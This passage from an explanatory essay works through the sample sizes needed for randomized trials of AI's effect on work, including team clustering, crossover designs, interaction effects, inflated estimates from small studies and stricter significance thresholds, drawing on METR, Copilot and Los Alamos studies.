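People in the same team share a manager, a project and good or bad months, so ten teammates provide less information than ten people from ten different teams. If a lottery assigns AI to whole teams of *m* people, the analyst should multiply the sample size by

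1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the within-team correlation, the share of the variance in people's results that comes from differences between teams.

The invented trial in the section on randomized access has teams of ten and ten tasks per person. Each person's average has a variance of 0.1485, of which 0.0225 comes from the team, so ρ is 0.15. If teammates' results were independent, detecting a 10% cut in time would take 16 × 0.1485/0.105², or about 215 people in each group. Allowing for shared teams multiplies this by 1 + 9 × 0.15 = 2.35, giving about 500 people, or 50 teams, in each group.

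Larger teams add little information. With the same correlation, a team of 100 provides about as much as six independent people, and no team provides as much as seven.

Ignoring the correlation makes the standard error too small by a factor of √2.35 ≈ 1.5. An AI with no effect would then produce a statistically significant result about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

### People as their own controls

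In a crossover design, each person works both with AI and without it, in random order, so lasting differences in ability cancel out. The saving depends on the correlation *r* between a person's result with AI and the same person's result without it:

people needed in a crossover = (1 − *r*)/2 × people needed in separate groups

If *r* is 0.8, 50 people who each work under both conditions can replace 500 who each work under only one. The reduction is smaller if AI helps some people much more than others, because this lowers *r*.

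METR might lose less statistical power than usual if it assigned AI by developer instead of by task. Becker and colleagues found that, after they adjusted for forecasts, knowing which developer did a task explained little more of the variation in how long tasks took, apparently because the forecasts already captured most of the differences between developers.

The main risk of a crossover trial is carry-over, when the first condition affects results in the second. For example, say a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 80 with AI, and people who have used the AI later save 6 minutes without it because of what they learned. Those who get the AI second show a saving of 20 minutes, but those who get it first show a saving of 14. The average is 17, so the trial understates the effect by 3 minutes.

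Having half the people work in each order cancels the effect of ordinary practice, which helps whichever condition comes second, but it does not cancel carry-over from the first condition. The analyst can look for carry-over by comparing the two orders, but this compares separate groups of people, so it has the low precision that the crossover was meant to avoid. A break between the conditions will not make people forget what they learned.

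Carry-over can also make AI look more helpful than it is. Becker and colleagues mention that developers who use AI a lot may get worse at working without it. Their AI-free tasks would then take longer, and AI would seem to save more time than it does.

### Thirty-six years for one fund manager

With only one person or team to judge, the sample consists of time. If a fund manager's true excess return is *a* per year and the yearly noise has a standard deviation of *s*, the t-statistic after *T* years averages

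(*a*/*s*) × √*T*

A manager who adds 2% a year with 6% noise needs (2 × 6/2)² = 36 years to reach an average t-statistic of 2. Even then, the actual t-statistic will be below 2 half the time because of luck. For 80% power the average must be 2.8, which takes (2.8 × 6/2)², or about 70 years. Splitting the 36 years into 432 months doesn't help, because each month contains a twelfth of the yearly return but more than a quarter of the yearly noise.

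A team using AI can be almost as hard to judge. Suppose AI raises its output by 5% and monthly noise is 10%. If the company knew exactly what the team would have produced without AI, it would need (2.8 × 10/5)², or about 31 months, to detect the gain. But it has to estimate that too, and if the team works half the months without AI, the total rises fourfold to about 125 months, over ten years, which is longer than any AI model stays on sale unchanged.

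AI is easier to study than fund managers because many people can do many tasks at the same time. Fifty people who each finish 22 tasks a month produce 1,100 tasks in one month. If the noise is like that in METR's first trial, this is enough to detect an average cut of 10% among those fifty. One of them working alone would need 50 months to finish as many tasks.

Random assignment also helps because tasks with and without AI take place in the same month, so anything that affects the whole month cancels out. Measurements from before the trial reduce the remaining noise, and a measure that correlates at 0.8 with the outcome cuts the required sample by 64%. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring people's performance on the task before random assignment.

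### Finding out who benefits

Finding out whether AI helps novices more than experts takes a much larger sample than finding out whether it saves time on average. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, explains why. With *N* tasks, half of them done with AI, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√*N*. If novices do half the tasks and experts the other half, the standard error of the difference between the AI's effects on the two groups is 4σ/√*N*, twice as large.

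The difference is also usually smaller than the average effect. If it is half as large, it is only a quarter as big relative to its standard error, so it needs 4² = 16 times the sample. The multiple depends on how much the groups differ:

| Minutes saved by novices | Minutes saved by experts | Average | Difference | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
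| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | The same |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends about four times the sample. That is enough only if the difference is as large as the average effect, which would be unusual for a tool that helps most people. If only a tenth of the tasks come from experts, the multiple in the first row rises from 16 to about 44.

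Adding tasks can't make up for having too few people here either, because novices and experts are different people. With a τ of 0.2, the minimum rises from 28 people to about 450.

### Why small studies exaggerate

A trial with enough data to detect the average effect 80% of the time has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference half that size. If it does find one, the estimate will probably be far too large. In a noisy study, a small true effect can reach significance only when luck has inflated it, so the significant estimates are mostly overestimates. The table assumes normally distributed luck and counts only significant estimates in the right direction:

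| Power | True effect, in standard errors | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.80 | 3.15 | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.96 | 2.76 | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 1.12 | 2.52 | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 0.68 | 2.43 | 3.6 times |

With METR's standard error of 0.079, no estimated slowdown smaller than 17% could have been statistically significant. If the true slowdown was 10%, the trial had about a 23% chance of reaching significance, and significant estimates from repeated trials would have averaged about 22%. This exaggeration arises when people publish or notice only significant results. A trial this unusual might have drawn attention even without a significant result, so the calculation doesn't show that the published 19% is an overestimate.

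In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and found that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. If times varied as much as in METR's trial, 48 people per group would give at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI cut the time by 30% or more. The times may have varied less, though, because everyone did the same task.

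Researchers who plan a trial from an inflated estimate of the effect will make it too small. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical pilot with 100 patients in each group, where 94% survive with treatment and 90% without. The estimated gain is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4 points. If the true gain is 1 point, the main trial needs 16 times as many patients as the pilot suggests.

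They propose starting from the effect *X* that the treatment has when it works as intended. If individual effects range from about zero to *X*, the average among people who respond is about half of *X*. The planner then allows for those whom the treatment doesn't affect at all:

average effect ≈ (1 − share unaffected) × 0.5*X*

Suppose a coding assistant cuts task time by 30% when all goes well. At the three companies that tested Copilot, 30% to 40% of developers never tried it, so a planner might assume that 35% are unaffected. If the other 65% average a 15% cut, the average across all developers is 0.65 × 15%, or about 10%. With METR's level of noise, a trial needs about 1,100 tasks to detect a 10% cut, compared with about 100 for a 30% cut.

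The halving is a rule of thumb, and Gelman and colleagues tried versions of the procedure on just three researchers. Even halving may be optimistic for AI, which can slow people down. But it makes planners think about people who gain little, whom a pilot's average can hide.

### A stricter threshold or a richer description

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new causal claims about AI. It argues that early findings set precedents and can influence high-stakes deployment decisions, and that researchers have many choices in how they analyse the data. It also cites evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences replicate, typically with effects less than half the original size. A looser threshold may be acceptable for direct replications and for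 preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

Suppose researchers run 100 trials, and AI has a real effect in 10 of them. With 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, they will typically find 8 of the real effects and report 4 or 5 false ones, so over a third of their discoveries will be wrong. With a threshold of 0.005 and the same power, about 5% will be wrong.

Keeping the same power at the stricter threshold takes about 70% more data, because the true effect must then be 2.81 + 0.84 = 3.65 standard errors instead of 2.8. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better evidence. Detecting an effect of that size requires roughly 165 to 300 people per group at the stricter threshold, compared with 100 to 180 at the usual one.

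If researchers tighten the threshold without adding data, power falls from 80% to 50%, and significant estimates overstate the true effect by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.1. For a safety team, missing a real danger half the time may be worse than a few false alarms. The guidelines partly address this by requiring effect sizes and intervals for every result and by treating p-values as a scale of evidence instead of a pass-or-fail test.

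Some of the best-known results would not meet the stricter threshold. The published estimates imply p-values of about 0.03 for METR's slowdown and 0.01 for the combined Copilot gain. The quality gain for individuals at Procter & Gamble meets it easily, with a p-value of about 0.0004.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which five novices with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five with only the internet tried to make bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed all three days of work. If AI made no difference, the AI group would have a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. Even if all five with AI had succeeded and all five without it had failed, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.008, so a trial of this size can't meet the 0.005 threshold.

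The Los Alamos researchers prefer description to hypothesis tests because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, success is hard to measure, and regulators do not currently need a single yes or no. They would rather record each participant's mistakes at every step. In earlier practice runs, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. That mistake suggests a possible safeguard, such as having the AI refuse to explain how to operate certain equipment, which a comparison of success rates would not have revealed.

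Their argument for describing the results is stronger than their argument against testing them. Differences between people increase the number of people needed, but they don't make an average impossible to estimate. If the true success rates were 60% and 20%, as on the first attempt, about 24 people per group would give 80% power at the usual significance threshold. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points would take closer to 400 per group.

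They also offer their own sample-size rule, while accepting that larger studies are better. They suggest at least 100 people in the AI group if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, so that the study can detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A 95% chance requires about 300 people.

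A single trial can use both approaches. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends screen recordings, chat logs and interviews to learn why an effect occurs. These records are useful from the first participant, but estimating the effect requires the full sample.

### Approximate sample sizes

The table assumes 80% power and a 5% significance level unless noted. For individuals' task times, σ is 0.62 in logs after adjustment for forecasts, and τ is 0.2 where the claim extends beyond the people tested. Teams have ten members who do ten tasks each, with a within-team correlation of 0.15. The figures also assume that nobody drops out, there is no carry-over, and everyone sticks to their assigned condition.

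| Question | Design | Approximate sample |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cut task time by 10% for these particular people? | Lottery over tasks | 1,100 tasks |
| Does it do so for people like them? | Lottery over tasks, 16 per person | 96 people, 1,500 tasks |
| Does it do so when whole teams have it? | Lottery over teams | 100 teams, 1,000 people |
| Does it help novices more than experts, by half the average effect? | Lottery over tasks, 16 per person, equal numbers of novices and experts | 1,500 people, 25,000 tasks |
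| Does it raise a quality score by 0.3 standard deviations? | Separate groups, one score per person | 360 people, or 600 at the 0.005 level |
| Does it raise novices' success rate from 45% to 55%? | Separate groups, one attempt per person | 800 people |
| Does one team gain 5%, with monthly noise of 10%? | Random half of months with AI | 125 months |
| Does a fund manager add 2% a year, with yearly noise of 6%? | Track record | 70 years |
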